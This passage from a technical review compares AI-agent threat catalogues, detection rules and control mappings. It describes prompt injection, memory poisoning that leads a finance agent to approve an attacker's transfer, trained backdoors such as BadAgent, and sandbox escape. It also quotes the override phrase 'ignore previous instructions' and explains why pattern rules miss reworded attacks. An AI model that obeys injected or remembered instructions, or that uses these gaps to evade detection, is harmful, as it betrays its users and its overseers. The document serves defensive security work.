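| AML.T0080.000 | Parent technique | A new tactic has no effect, but a new parent makes the number wrong |
| SAF-T1001 | Tactic | The number stops matching the tactic, or has to change |
| ASI01 | Place in the list | The code comes to mean a different risk |
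| ATR-2026-00075 | Year and serial number | None, because the category is a separate field |
| SOUL-POISON | A short description | None, unless the description no longer fits |
| T-2001 (OpenA2A) | Stage of the attack | A new stage calls for a number from another range |

GenSecAI could plausibly move history poisoning to another AATT category. OSSASAI lists it as C4, under coercion, but one of its variants, C4.4, is malicious content that persists across sessions, and AATT has a separate category for persistence. If GenSecAI moved the type there, it would become P4 and all four of its variants would need new codes. An old incident report citing C4.4 would then refer to a code that no longer exists, or to an unrelated attack if someone reused the code.

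MITRE avoids most of this trouble by storing relationships outside the codes. In the ATLAS data, a link labelled "achieves" connects AML.T0080 to the persistence tactic, and a link labelled "specializes" connects each sub-technique to its parent. MITRE can change a technique's tactic by editing one link, and can give a technique several tactics. AML.T0053, the invocation of an agent's tools, has three. OpenSSF lists each technique under only one tactic, which may be why SAF-MCP has both a "tool shadowing attack" under initial access (SAF-T1008) and "cross-server tool shadowing" under privilege escalation (SAF-T1301).

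The weak point in MITRE's scheme is that each sub-technique's number includes its parent's number. If MITRE moved memory poisoning to another parent, it would have to issue a new number or keep one that points to the wrong parent. Each entry also has a UUID, an identifier made for software, which could link the old and new numbers if MITRE kept it unchanged.

OpenSSF's mismatched numbers do little harm by comparison. SAF-T2106 may mislead someone who guesses the tactic from the digits, but readers of a report that cites it can still find the right entry. Correcting a slightly misleading code would break every reference to it, so it is usually better to leave the code unchanged.

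### What a variant code is for

People use these codes mainly to record incidents, write tests and label detection rules, and each job needs a different amount of detail.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sends an AI assistant a prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft gave the practice a new name but also tagged it with the ATLAS codes for context poisoning (AML.T0080) and prompt injection (AML.T0051). Anyone collecting reports of context poisoning can therefore find this one without knowing Microsoft's name for it.

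Microsoft cited only the parent techniques. For context poisoning it could have been more exact, since the instructions target the assistant's memory and AML.T0080.000 covers precisely that. Prompt injection is harder, because none of MITRE's three sub-techniques is a clean fit:

- The text arrived in the user's prompt, as in a direct injection, but a company wrote it.
- The company's link might count as the separate channel that makes an injection indirect.
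- Triggered injection takes effect through a user's action or an event in the victim's environment, and in this case the user clicked a button.

The parent code was the safer choice, because a guess at the sub-technique would have made the record look more exact than it was.

Testers need to be more specific. A test of direct injection needs only a message typed to the agent, whereas a test of indirect injection needs a document or web page that the agent will fetch during some other task. If testers report only that an agent passed AATT-C1, readers can't tell which kind of injection they tried.

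Detection rules have a similar problem. A sample rule from Agent Threat Rules, ATR-2026-00001, looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and close variations, and cites AML.T0051. Someone who counted the techniques with at least one rule would mark prompt injection as covered because a rule matches that phrase. A sub-technique code would narrow the claim but still wouldn't show how many indirect injections the rule catches. AATT's variant codes are less useful for choosing safeguards, since OSSASAI attaches controls to the whole type.

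### Four variants that overlap

AATT divides prompt injection into four variants:

| Code | Variant | OSSASAI's description, in brief | Property that defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1.1 | Direct | An attempt to override instructions in the user's input | Delivery route |
| C1.2 | Indirect | An injection hidden in content the agent processes | Delivery route |
| C1.3 | Jailbreak | An attempt to remove safety constraints | Aim |
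| C1.4 | Recursive | An injection that generates further injections | Propagation |

Every injection has a delivery route, whatever its aim, so a jailbreak is also always direct or indirect. OSSASAI's own examples overlap. Its jailbreak example tells the agent that it is now in developer mode, which is also a direct injection if the user types it. Its recursive example asks the agent to write a function with an injection in the accompanying documentation, so the attack arrives by one route and then spreads. A web page could hide an instruction that removes the agent's safety limits and copies itself into new files, which would fit C1.2, C1.3 and C1.4 at once.

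This can make counts inaccurate. If one analyst files a typed jailbreak as C1.1 and another files the same attack as C1.3, a search for direct injections finds only the first record. Three separate fields would solve the problem: the route, whether the attack tries to remove safety limits, and whether it reproduces itself. With two possible answers for each field, there would be 8 combinations, and every attack would fit exactly one. Until OSSASAI makes such a change, analysts can record every variant that applies.

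MITRE's list is tidier because it makes jailbreaking a separate technique, AML.T0054, partly for the good reason that an attacker with a copy of the model can remove its safeguards by changing its weights, without injecting a prompt. But its injection sub-techniques still mix two properties. "Direct" and "indirect" describe the route, while "triggered" describes what sets the attack off. Hidden text in a document that takes effect when a certain email arrives is both indirect and triggered. MITRE added "triggered" in November 2025, two years after the other two.

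### When an attack deserves its own record

Truong-Le and colleagues needed a stricter definition because they were counting attacks. They call their unit an atomic attack. They make separate records only when the causal mechanism or the part of the system under attack differs materially, or when a difference in the attacker's access, the delivery, the insertion point, the activation condition or an indispensable target results in a different attack process.

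An attack doesn't become a separate variant just because it differs in other ways, such as terminology, prompt wording, victim model, experimental set-up, the attacker's objective or the damage done. An attack with several stages or effects can also remain one record.

The rule therefore allows a single record to cover malicious instructions in web pages, emails and tool outputs. Conversely, one malicious file can contain two attacks, for instance text that the agent obeys and code that the computer runs.

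The rule would probably keep direct and indirect injection separate in AATT's list, because the attacker needs different access for each. A jailbreak wouldn't get its own record just because its objective differs. Whether recursive injection would get one is arguable. Truong-Le and colleagues record propagation in a separate field, but an injection that takes effect only when a second agent reads it might count as a different process.

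That last case shows how much the rule depends on the coder's judgement. A change of delivery justifies a new record only if it produces "a different attack process", and two careful coders can disagree about whether it does.

The review's two coders often listed different attacks. One identified 280 and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct identifiers (45%) appeared in both lists. Another 116 were only in the longer list and 87 only in the shorter one. For safeguards, the coders made 412 and 218 records and shared 172 identifiers.

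Some unmatched records may be attacks that one coder noticed and the other missed. Others may come from splitting, where one coder made two records of what the other treated as one attack. Truong-Le and colleagues report a single figure for both kinds of mismatch, so the effect of the atomicity rule alone is unknown.

The resolver's final list had 284 attacks, though a different team using the same sources could easily have reached a different total. Truong-Le and colleagues kept a table linking the coders' original identifiers to the final ones, so others can trace each decision. The resolver could also change an attack's class without changing its identifier, because the class is a separate field. In F006-A03, for example, F006 marks the source and A03 marks the attack.

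### Counting entries

AATT has 84 variants, but this count is a poor measure of how many attacks exist. Nineteen of its 21 types have exactly four variants each, while resource exhaustion has five and infinite loops have three. Attacks as different as prompt injection, sandbox escape and compromised dependencies are unlikely to all come in exactly four forms, so the catalogue's regular layout probably influenced the number.

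Some of the 84 also overlap across types. OSSASAI's example of an agent reading out a sensitive file (E1.1) involves a private login key, so it also fits under reading credential files (E3.2). The five kinds of resource exhaustion differ only in whether processor time, memory, disk space, bandwidth or API quota runs out. A coder using the atomicity rule might merge several of them.

SAF-MCP is almost the same size as AATT. OpenSSF gives SAF-MCP's total as 85 techniques, although its table lists 86. But the two catalogues cover different attacks in detail. Eight SAF-MCP entries mention OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another, while the nearest match in AATT is a single variant, token theft (E3.4). AATT has more detail on prompt injection, with four variants compared with two SAF-MCP techniques that have "prompt injection" in their names. Agent Threat Rules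 has 223 rules in its prompt-injection category because its entries are patterns to look for rather than kinds of attack.

Totals can also grow quickly without a matching growth in attacks. Socket's package page, *agent-threat-rules*, gives 450 rules at version 3.0.5, and the project's own later count is 652. New rules may well improve detection, but many can address the same attack. Coverage percentages also depend on how a catalogue divides techniques. Agent Threat Rules reports that it covers 78 of 85 SAF-MCP techniques, or 91.8%, and that figure would change if OpenSSF merged its OAuth entries or split prompt injection more finely.

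Checking which attacks from a fixed set each catalogue can describe, and how precisely, is a better way to compare catalogues than counting their entries.

### Files that software can read

Several publishers distribute their catalogues as data files as well as web pages. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) provides all of ATLAS in a single file written in YAML, a plain-text format that uses indentation to structure names and values. MITRE also offers ATLAS in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which its *ATT&CK Data & Tools* describes as a language and file format for exchanging information about cyber threats. MITRE publishes ATT&CK as STIX 2.0 and 2.1 files and builds the ATT&CK website from them.

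With such a file, a program can follow the links between entries to list, for example, every technique that achieves persistence or every sub-technique of AML.T0080. It can also use the dates on each entry to find what MITRE has changed since a company last reviewed its defences. Someone relying on the website would have to compare the pages by hand or write a program to extract the same information from their text. For AATT's web page, such a program would also have to add the missing prefix to each variant.

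A shared format lets other products import a whole catalogue. ThreatQ, a platform for managing threat information, imports the ATLAS STIX file and turns each technique into an "attack pattern" with its tactics, references and description. AEGIS's *Data Downloads* offers ATX-1 as a STIX 2.1 bundle containing tactics, techniques, mitigations and their relationships. It also offers a layer for ATT&CK Navigator, MITRE's tool for viewing and annotating a matrix of techniques.

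Stable codes also let separate databases refer to the same entry. MITRE D3FEND, a different MITRE knowledge base that links attacks to the digital objects they affect, reuses AML.T0080 for its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. That entry doesn't list any affected objects yet. Contributors can add them under the shared code, but for now defenders learn nothing new from the entry.

Software can check entries too. MITRE's website checks uploaded case studies against a schema, which defines the fields a file must contain. Agent Threat Rules has commands that check a rule's format and run its built-in tests. It also maintains a separate catalogue of 80 attack techniques. Whenever someone proposes a change to this catalogue, a script confirms that every ATLAS code it cites exists. These checks catch typing errors and missing fields, but a technique that cites a real ATLAS code for the wrong attack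 would still pass.

Changes to a data file's format can also break the programs that read it. MITRE's older sample code looks for the tactics inside a list called "matrices", but the 2026 file puts them at the top level, so that code would fail even if every technique had stayed the same. MITRE therefore gives the file two version numbers, 6.0.0 for the format and 2026.07 for the content, and users need to track both.

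## How catalogues describe detection

A shared identifier shows which attack an alert concerns, but someone first has to produce the alert. The help that catalogues give with this ranges from a three-word phrase to a rule that an engineer can install the same day. Poisoned agent memory is a useful test case because several catalogues cover it and the malicious text can sit in storage for days before it has any effect.

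### From phrases to rule sets

AATT has the briefest detection content. For history poisoning, GenSecAI lists "history integrity verification", "cross-session pattern analysis" and "memory content scanning", and for prompt injection it includes "behavioral anomaly detection". A designer can use these phrases as a reminder to plan for detection, but an engineer still has to decide what to log and what counts as an anomaly. The listed methods also include strong authentication, rate limiting and execution timeouts, which prevent or limit attacks rather than detect them.

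A described signal is more helpful because it names observable events. Shivaa's *SAFE-T1702* (now SAF-T1702) covers poisoning of memory shared by several agents. One signal it describes is a low-privilege user saving text that contains high-privilege terms such as "admin". Another is an agent retrieving a memory and immediately running a sensitive tool that the current user didn't request.

ATT&CK divides detection into three linked records. A detection strategy sets out the general approach to catching a technique, an analytic gives the logic for a particular platform, and a data component names a kind of data that the analytic needs, such as process creation or file access. According to MITRE, the October 2026 version has 703 strategies, 1,770 analytics and 106 data components for enterprise systems, or nearly one strategy for each of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques. A company that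 doesn't collect a certain kind of data can follow the links to find the analytics it can't run. Most of this content concerns ordinary computers and networks. The nearest general component for a write to an agent's memory is "application log content", which depends on what the application records.

OpenSSF promises detection rules for each SAF-MCP technique. The two memory rules below use Sigma, an open format that conversion tools can translate into searches for many log systems. Agent Threat Rules uses its own format and supplies software to run its rules.

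| Level | Example | What the defender still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | AATT | Choose the data, the logic and the threshold |
| Described signal | Indicators in SAF-MCP | Write the logic and find the logs |
| Linked strategy, analytic and data component | ATT&CK | Adapt the logic to local systems |
| Example rule | Sigma rules in SAF-MCP | Match the field names, test and tune |
| Maintained rule set | Agent Threat Rules | Connect it to the agent and handle false alarms |

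### What to log when memory is poisoned

In Shivaa's scenario, an outsider chats with a company's support bot. The bot saves its conversations in a vector database, which allows searches by meaning instead of exact wording. The outsider's message looks like a note about billing but contains an instruction to approve a transfer. Later, a finance agent searches the same database for billing enquiries, retrieves the message and follows the instruction.

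An investigator would need four records to reconstruct this:

- the write, with the saved text, the time and an identifier for the memory entry
- the origin of the text, including the user or document that supplied it
- the retrieval, with the entry's identifier and the agent that received it
- the resulting tool call, with its arguments and the user request it was meant to serve

The entry's identifier connects the write to the retrieval. The connection to the tool call is weaker, because the agent's context may contain dozens of memories and the log can't show which one influenced the model.

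Some of these records may not exist. trackr.live's *Agent Memory Poisoning Survives the Session* says in its title that "nobody logs" the write path. Retrievals can also go unrecorded if the scaffolding inserts saved memories automatically instead of having the agent call a search tool.

Origin matters because harmful and harmless memories can look alike. AATMF's *Memory Instruction Injection*, an entry in another open catalogue, compares a request to remember the user's name with one to remember that the user is a security researcher who should always get detailed technical answers. The memory system handles both in the same way, but the second could loosen the agent's safety limits in later sessions. Ordinary users also give standing instructions, such as to use metric units. According to trackr.live, a rule that looks for this kind of phrasing can fire several thousand times a day. Limiting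 the rule to text from tools and retrieved documents reduces the alerts to a number a person can review, although it still fires too often.

That filter would miss Shivaa's outsider, who types the malicious text as a user. It could also miss the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported, because each button's link fills in the user's prompt. A better log would distinguish staff from outsiders and typed text from text that came from a link. Microsoft also describes attackers who trick users into pasting the instruction themselves, and that text would still look like the user's own in that log.

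### Two example rules from SAF-MCP

The SAFE-MCP Team's *SAFE-T1204* (2025) covers a malicious agent that writes itself into long-term memory. The rule reads events from the vector database and fires when one event meets three conditions:

- The operation is a write or an update.
- The metadata marks the entry as high priority, persistent across sessions or never expiring.
- The text contains "execute", "command" or "system".

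This would catch the example in the same entry, which tells the model to check for system updates and run pending commands. It would miss a memory that tells an assistant to recommend one company first, because that instruction doesn't need any of the three words. It would also miss an attacker's text saved with ordinary metadata. The SAFE-MCP Team lists legitimate maintenance notes and security notices as likely false alarms.

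Shivaa's rule checks tool calls instead. It fires when the tool's name contains a term such as "save_memory" and the parameters contain either a suspicious keyword or a sign of encoded data. It would miss a memory tool called "remember" and anything the scaffolding saves without a tool call. The keywords also match parts of words, so a note that a customer works in hospital administration would trigger a high-severity alert because "administration" contains "admin". One of the signs of encoded data is a double equals sign, which is also common in program code.

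Neither rule checks retrievals or later tool calls, although Shivaa lists both among the signs of an attack. Both rules have the status "experimental", and both entries warn that the patterns are only examples. The SAFE-MCP Team marks its technique as "not observed in production", so the team probably had no captured attack to test the rule against.

A rule that checks an agent's actions is harder to evade by rewording the malicious instruction. Splunk's *MCP Filesystem Server Suspicious Extension Write* checks the extensions of files that an agent writes through an MCP server, looking for scripts and executable programs. The rule works however the attacker phrased the instruction, but it can't detect a poisoned memory that leads to a bank transfer rather than a file write.

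### One Agent Threat Rules entry, field by field

The project's sample rule, ATR-2026-00001, shows what a rule needs before software can run it. In the version that Agent Threat Rules published in June 2026, it has these fields:

- **Identifier and title.** The title is "System Prompt Override Attempt".
- **Status and maturity.** Both are "stable". The engine, which is the software that applies the rules, must skip drafts and deprecated rules unless its user asks for them.
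- **Severity.** This is "high", on a five-step scale from informational to critical. The engine must report the severity and the identifier with every match.
- **Schema version.** This gives the version of the rule format.
- **Scan target.** The rule applies to MCP exchanges. An engine must not run it on skill files, so catching the same phrase there takes another rule.
- **Description.** One sentence explains the attack for human readers.
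- **Detection.** The rule searches the content for a regular expression, which is a formal text pattern. This one matches "ignore previous instructions", with or without "all" after the first word, in capitals or lower case. A rule can have several patterns, and the setting "any" means that one match is enough.
- **References.** These link the rule to prompt injection in ATLAS and in OWASP's list for LLM applications, and to agent goal hijack in the agentic list. They have no effect on matching.
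- **Test cases.** One text should trigger the rule. The other, a polite request to ignore a typo in an earlier message, should not.

Stable rules need at least five test cases of each kind, so the project presumably shortened this one for illustration. The two cases shown reveal little about how well the pattern works. It misses "Ignore your previous instructions" because of one extra word, and it matches a news article that quotes the original phrase.

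The project has a general rule for agent memory manipulation and another for a memory-poisoning flaw in Spring AI, a Java toolkit. The data-poisoning category, which includes memory manipulation, has only 5 of the 652 rules. Rules for prompt injection may also catch malicious text before it reaches memory, if the engine scans the text and the wording matches a pattern.

### Measured performance

Detection tests commonly use three measures. Recall is the share of attacks that the rules flag, precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the rules flag.

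Agent Threat Rules ran the following tests itself on 16 June 2026, using version 3.5.0. garak is NVIDIA's tool for testing language models.

| Test set | Samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online, from garak | 650 | 97.2% |
| All garak attack families | 3,475 | 38.3% |
| HackAPrompt, from a prompt-injection contest | 4,780 | 69.6% |
| PINT-format set of attacks and harmless text | 850 | 63.6% |
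| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% |
| Anthropic's red-team attempts | 4,957 | 99.1% |
| AdvBench, requests for harmful content | 520 | 2.1% |
| The project's own test set | 341 | 89.7% |

The Agent Threat Rules project describes PromptBench and PromptInject as sets of paraphrased attacks that text patterns can't match. Its maintainer, Adam Lin, told the news site Help Net Security that every rule in those evaluations had passed its own tests. A rule's tests therefore show that its pattern works as its author intended, but not that it will catch an attack that is worded differently.

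Low recall on AdvBench is less of a concern, because its samples ask a model for harmful content and the rules mainly target prompt injection. But that explanation fits poorly with the 99.1% recall on Anthropic's red-team attempts, which are also largely attempts to get harmful content. The project doesn't explain the difference.

More rules have brought little improvement on the 850-sample set. An older version of the Agent Threat Rules website advertises 100 rules on its *Integrate* page and gives a recall of 61.2% on its *Research* page. By 23 May 2026, with about 450 rules, the project reported 63.2%. About 200 more rules raised this to 63.6%. Some of the new rules cover attacks that the set doesn't include, but the slow rise would also be expected if each new pattern catches only a few more wordings.

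The project reports 100% precision for most of its test sets, but many of those contain only attacks, so false alarms were impossible. The 850-sample set also includes harmless text, and the project reports 99.7% precision and a false-positive rate of 0.25% on it. Those figures imply one false alarm among about 400 harmless samples.

On a larger set of 65,000 harmless samples, the default "hunt" setting flagged about 9%. The stricter "enforce" setting, which uses only stable rules with an additional check, flagged about 0.24%. This difference matters a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose 100,000 messages include 100 attacks and the default setting catches 63.6% of them. It would flag about 64 attacks and 8,991 harmless messages, so only about one alert in 140 would be real. The stricter setting would produce about 240 false alarms, but it also catches fewer attacks, and the project does not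 report its recall.

The Agent Threat Rules project has also scanned 96,096 published agent skills and flagged 1,302 of them. Its documentation lists 751 of these as confirmed malware (57.7%), but its home page lists 552 (42.4%). Either figure suggests that the rules found real malware. How much they missed is unknown, because the project had no labels for the skills it didn't flag.

For memory, Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a tool that combines text detectors with checks for unusual size and for changes to protected entries. In a benchmark of 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples, it caught 37 attacks and raised no false alarms. Fifteen harmless samples are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, since a tool with a true rate of 18% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 15 samples.

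Independent tests would be more convincing than these. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an organisation that sets standards for testing anti-malware products, focuses on scenarios where the tester can observe and validate the agent's chain of actions. Such a test could show whether a product detected the poisoned memory when the agent saved it, when the agent retrieved it, or only when the agent tried to move the money.

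### Why one event seldom identifies an attack

Every step in Shivaa's scenario can be routine work. A support bot saves a conversation, and a finance agent searches its memory and approves a transfer. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examines the same problem in ordinary computer security. It defines an ambiguous technique as one "whose observable characteristics are insufficient to determine intent". Its example is looking up a computer's network settings, which both administrators and intruders do.

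Feffer and colleagues use three kinds of context to tell the cases apart. Peripheral context is outside intelligence about likely attackers. Chain-level context comes from other techniques used before, during or after the event, and technique-level context covers who acted, what they did, when and where. For the poisoned memory, an analyst could ask whether an outsider wrote the entry, whether the text contains an instruction, whether the transfer came soon after the retrieval, and whether the database serves agents with different privileges. No single answer would prove an attack, since a customer may write to the support bot about a refund that the finance agent should approve.

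Feffer and colleagues also describe two ways to combine events. Direct correlation requires a set of dependent actions, such as an outsider's write, the retrieval of that entry and an unrequested transfer. Loose correlation looks for several weak signals involving one user or system, without requiring an exact sequence. They found that the drawbacks of enforcing a strict order often outweigh the benefits. Poisoned memory may suit direct correlation better than most attacks do, because the entry's identifier can connect the write to the retrieval, provided the company logs both.

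Agent Threat Rules can't make that connection, because its engine evaluates each event separately. A system that combines events may still miss the link if it searches only the last hour and the outsider wrote the entry a week ago. Storing the origin with the memory would help, since each retrieval would then show where the text came from, even after the company had deleted the old logs. The delay between writing and retrieval also gives defenders time to scan stored memories and remove a poisoned one before any agent reads it.

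More elaborate detectors also have trouble with actions that an agent has permission to take. *ADR* (2026) presents a detection system for companies' agents. The system found 28 of 42 attacks in its developers' own benchmark, with no false alarms. It caught all five attempts to bypass security controls but only one of five cases of permission abuse, though five cases are too few for a firm conclusion. On a separate prompt-injection test, it found all 38 attacks with three false alarms, while Meta's LlamaFirewall found 37 with 21 false alarms.

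Collecting every possible log would be expensive, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Minimum Telemetry Requirements* defines the smallest useful set as the narrowest data collection that still meets the goal of detecting an ambiguous technique. The Center's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* scores alternative sources by combining seven measures: fidelity, noise, timeliness, context, coverage, robustness and cost. A log of memory writes that omits their origin would cost less than one that includes it, but would score poorly on context.

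A technique can also have several implementations, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) defines as behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. An attacker might poison memory through a save tool, a document that the agent summarises, or a direct write to the database. Shivaa's rule covers only the first of these.

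## How attacks are mapped to mitigating controls

An alert about a poisoned memory can help an analyst find the attack, but someone still has to decide how to keep malicious text out of memory and how to limit what an agent does with it. Most catalogues therefore link each attack to one or more controls. The full set of these links is called the control mapping.

Control mappings are many-to-many, since one attack usually has several controls and one control usually addresses several attacks. AATT's 21 threat types and OSSASAI's 30 controls make 630 possible pairs, and GenSecAI links 59 of them.

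A missing link between an attack and a control is hard to interpret. For any of the other 571 pairs, GenSecAI may have judged the control irrelevant or may never have considered the pair. The existing links are also ambiguous, because people use them to make three different claims.

### Relevant, tested or effective

In the web-page attack, where hidden text made an agent send out a password file, one of the recommended controls was a list of approved addresses for outbound traffic. A link between that control and the attack could mean that:

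- the control is relevant, because it acts on something the attack needs (here, a way to send the password out)
- someone has tested the control against this attack and reported the result
- the control stops the attack, at least under stated conditions

A control can be called relevant to an attack based only on an argument about how the attack works. Calling it tested requires an experiment, whatever the result, and claiming that it stops the attack requires an experiment showing that it does. A control can therefore be both relevant and tested but still nearly useless against the attack.

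In their review of attacks on agents, Truong-Le and colleagues keep these claims apart. One of their diagrams connects attack classes to eight families of defence, and they warn that its links show "qualitative mitigation relevance, not measured effectiveness". They also record links between individual attacks and individual safeguards, but only where a source explicitly makes the connection or tests it. If a source tested the safeguard against that attack, they rate the result:

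- **Strong:** the safeguard addresses the core mechanism and leaves little attack success under the tested conditions.
- **Partial:** it meaningfully reduces the attack's success or impact but leaves important gaps.
- **Limited:** the protection is weak, indirect, brittle or highly dependent on assumptions.

They mark all other links "not evaluated" rather than guess at a rating. Three of their worked examples show how far a control's relevance to an attack can differ from its results against that attack.

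| Attack | Relevant families of defence | Safeguards in the source, with rating |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an MCP tool description | Metadata validation; runtime monitoring | Filtering based on LlamaGuard, a safety classifier (limited); self-correction by the agent (partial) |
| AgentPoison, which plants text in an agent's document store | Memory governance; detection | Perplexity filter (limited); rephrasing the query (limited) |
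| BadAgent, which trains a hidden trigger into the model | Detection; recovery | Further training on clean data (limited) |

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. Rephrasing rewords the user's query to try to remove the wording that retrieves the poisoned text. Both are relevant to AgentPoison because they act on the retrieval step it depends on, but neither gave much protection when researchers tested them. Self-correction received a better rating, but it may only repair the consequences after the agent has acted on the hidden instructions.

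### Links with a reason but no rating

ATT&CK links an attack to a mitigation by giving the mitigation's number and name, with a sentence on how it applies. In MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), for example, the entry on sending stolen data to a code repository lists one mitigation, M1021, "Restrict Web-Based Content". According to the accompanying sentence, web proxies can enforce a policy against unauthorised external services. ATLAS uses the same format.

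A link of this kind indicates only that a control is relevant to an attack, but the accompanying sentence lets readers judge whether the reasoning applies to them. For example, a company whose developers use GitHub every day would have to authorise the site, and the proxy might then let data through to an attacker's repository there. AATT's links are only codes, so readers have to work out the reasoning themselves.

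CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, which reviews frameworks including ATT&CK, ATLAS and OWASP's agentic threats document, lists "inadequate controls for adversarial attacks" among the gaps it found. Mapping more attacks to the existing controls wouldn't close that gap.

Some researchers treat a relevance link as evidence that a defence works. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) propose seven layers of controls, from infrastructure to monitoring, and evaluate the framework by matching the layers to ATLAS tactics. For example, they match exfiltration to the data and infrastructure layers. They write that this "provides framework validity" against the industry standard. The matching shows that the framework has controls relevant to each of 12 tactics, but ineffective controls would match just as well. Their table also leaves out the two tactics specific to AI.

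### SAF-MCP's effectiveness labels

SAF-MCP has 48 mitigations. Each has a type, such as input validation, cryptographic control or isolation, and an effectiveness label that stands for a percentage.

| Label | Share of targeted attacks prevented | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% or more | 26 |
| Medium-High | 60–80% | 14 |
| Medium | 40–60% | 8 |
| Low | Less than 40% | 0 |

These counts come from the individual entries. OpenSSF's summary gives 27, 15 and 6, perhaps because a few ratings changed after it was written.

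The list cites no tests to support its percentages, and some of the ratings can't mean what the definitions say. Audit logging is rated Medium-High, meaning it prevents 60–80% of the attacks it targets, but a log by itself only records them. Anomaly detection is rated High, but someone or something still has to act on the alarm. "Behavioral Monitoring" (SAF-M-11) is rated High and "Behavioural Monitoring" (SAF-M-44) Medium-High, although both are detective controls. The ratings are probably the contributors' opinions, which can be useful, but the percentages make them look like measurements.

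Each label also applies to a mitigation as a whole, although effectiveness depends on the attack. The recall of Agent Threat Rules ranged from 0% to 99% across different sets of attacks, so no single percentage could summarise it. OpenSSF gives only one mitigation, the separation of control flow from data flow (SAF-M-1), a different kind of label, "High (Provable Security)". A proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, but only in systems that satisfy its assumptions.

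Even if a control does have an 80% chance of blocking each attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure would probably do better.

OpenSSF advises combining mitigations from different categories. This is sensible because such mitigations are more likely to fail for different reasons. Two controls that each let through 20% of attacks would together let through 4% if their failures were independent, but still 20% if the same attacks got past both.

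### OSSASAI's requirements, evidence and checks

The control catalogue in OSSASAI has 30 controls in eight domains. GenSecAI describes what an operator must do and how to verify it, but gives no percentages.

| Domain | Controls | Subject | Controls that AATT links to no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (GEN) | 5 | Principles such as secure defaults, and audit logs | GEN-01, GEN-03, GEN-04 |
| Control plane (CP) | 4 | Administrators' access and configuration | None |
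| Identity and session (ID) | 3 | Unknown senders and separation of users | None |
| Tool blast radius (TB) | 4 | Limits on what tools can do | TB-04 |
| Local state (LS) | 4 | Stored secrets, logs and memory | LS-04 |
| Supply chain (SC) | 3 | Plugins, builds and signatures | None |
| Formal verification (FV) | 3 | Mathematical checks of security rules | FV-03 |
| Network security (NS) | 4 | Encryption, certificates, endpoints and monitoring | NS-01, NS-03 |

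Control TB-04 in OSSASAI's *Tool Blast Radius* requires systems to restrict outbound channels such as web traffic, email and chat, and by default to prevent secrets from being sent. As evidence, the operator provides its policy for outbound traffic and its rules for redacting sensitive data. To check the control, a tester puts a made-up secret in a file and tells the agent to send the contents to an outside website. The control passes if the system blocks the request or redacts the secret.

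That check simulates a small attack on the operator's own system, so it tests more than whether a setting is on. OSSASAI's *Local State* has a similar check for LS-03, which requires agents to treat retrieved memories as untrusted. The tester saves a malicious instruction as a memory, gets the agent to retrieve it, and sees whether the agent obeys. Either check could support a claim that someone had tested the control against the attack, but only for one agent and one wording of the attack.

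Other checks only inspect the configuration. LS-01 requires restrictive permissions on files that hold credentials, and its check reads those permissions. A pass means that the files have the right settings, but the check does not test whether an agent would follow instructions in a web page.

When a catalogue links an attack to a control that has a suitable simulated attack, the operator gets a ready-made test, but if the link is to the wrong control, the operator can pass that control's check without learning anything about the attack.

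### AATT's links against the control titles

OSSASAI lists traceability to AATT as a design principle. Many of the links in version 0.2.0, the latest release in OSSASAI's *Version History* (2026), make sense. History poisoning maps to LS-03, which covers instructions injected through memory, and malicious plugins map to an inventory of trusted plugins and to signed artifacts. Several other links are hard to explain.

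GenSecAI lists three controls for data exfiltration (E1): least-privilege tools (TB-01), redaction of logs (LS-02) and analysis of network traffic (NS-04). It omits TB-04, "Outbound Data Exfiltration Controls". TB-01 partly fills this gap because it also requires minimal outbound network access. But TB-04, unlike log redaction, explicitly covers email and chat and is meant to keep secrets from leaving even when the agent is allowed to contact the destination.

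For sandbox escape (E5), GenSecAI lists least-privilege tools, approval gates and formal verification. It omits TB-03, "Sandboxing for Untrusted Contexts", even though the control catalogue names sandbox escape as the primary threat that TB-03 addresses. An engineer worried about escapes would want to start with TB-03, because it includes tests that try to escape from the sandbox and recommends stronger isolation for high-risk systems.

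LS-01, "Secrets Protected at Rest", is the most frequently linked control. It appears under prompt injection, context manipulation, history poisoning, memory leakage, data corruption and the installation of malicious hooks. It doesn't appear under credential exposure (E3), although one variant of that type is reading credential files.

Eight of the 30 controls are not mapped to any attack. Three of these are broad principles, such as secure defaults and defence in depth, which would fit almost any attack, so mapping them to a particular one would add little information. TB-04 is the most serious omission.

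The count of eight controls without an attack holds only for AATT's own lists. OSSASAI's *Network Security* page also links controls to attacks, and three of its links are missing from AATT: encrypted connections (NS-01) to data exfiltration, and endpoint security (NS-03) to identity spoofing and resource exhaustion. AATT links certificate validation (NS-02) to the abuse of update mechanisms, but *Network Security* does not. Together, the two pages contain six links for network controls and agree on only two. Counting links from either page leaves at most six controls without an attack.

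### Three lists for prompt injection

The standard also gives three inconsistent lists of controls for prompt injection. One is in AATT, another is in the control catalogue's Top 10 of failure modes, and the third is in the threat model, where GenSecAI describes the web-page attack.

| Control | AATT (C1) | Top 10 | Web-page attack | Lowest level at which it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB-01: least-privilege tools | | Yes | Yes | L1 |
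| TB-02: approval gates | Yes | Yes | | L2 (L1 on one page) |
| TB-04: outbound data controls | | | Yes | L2 |
| ID-01: verification of new contacts | Yes | | | L2 |
| ID-02: session isolation | | Yes | | L1 |
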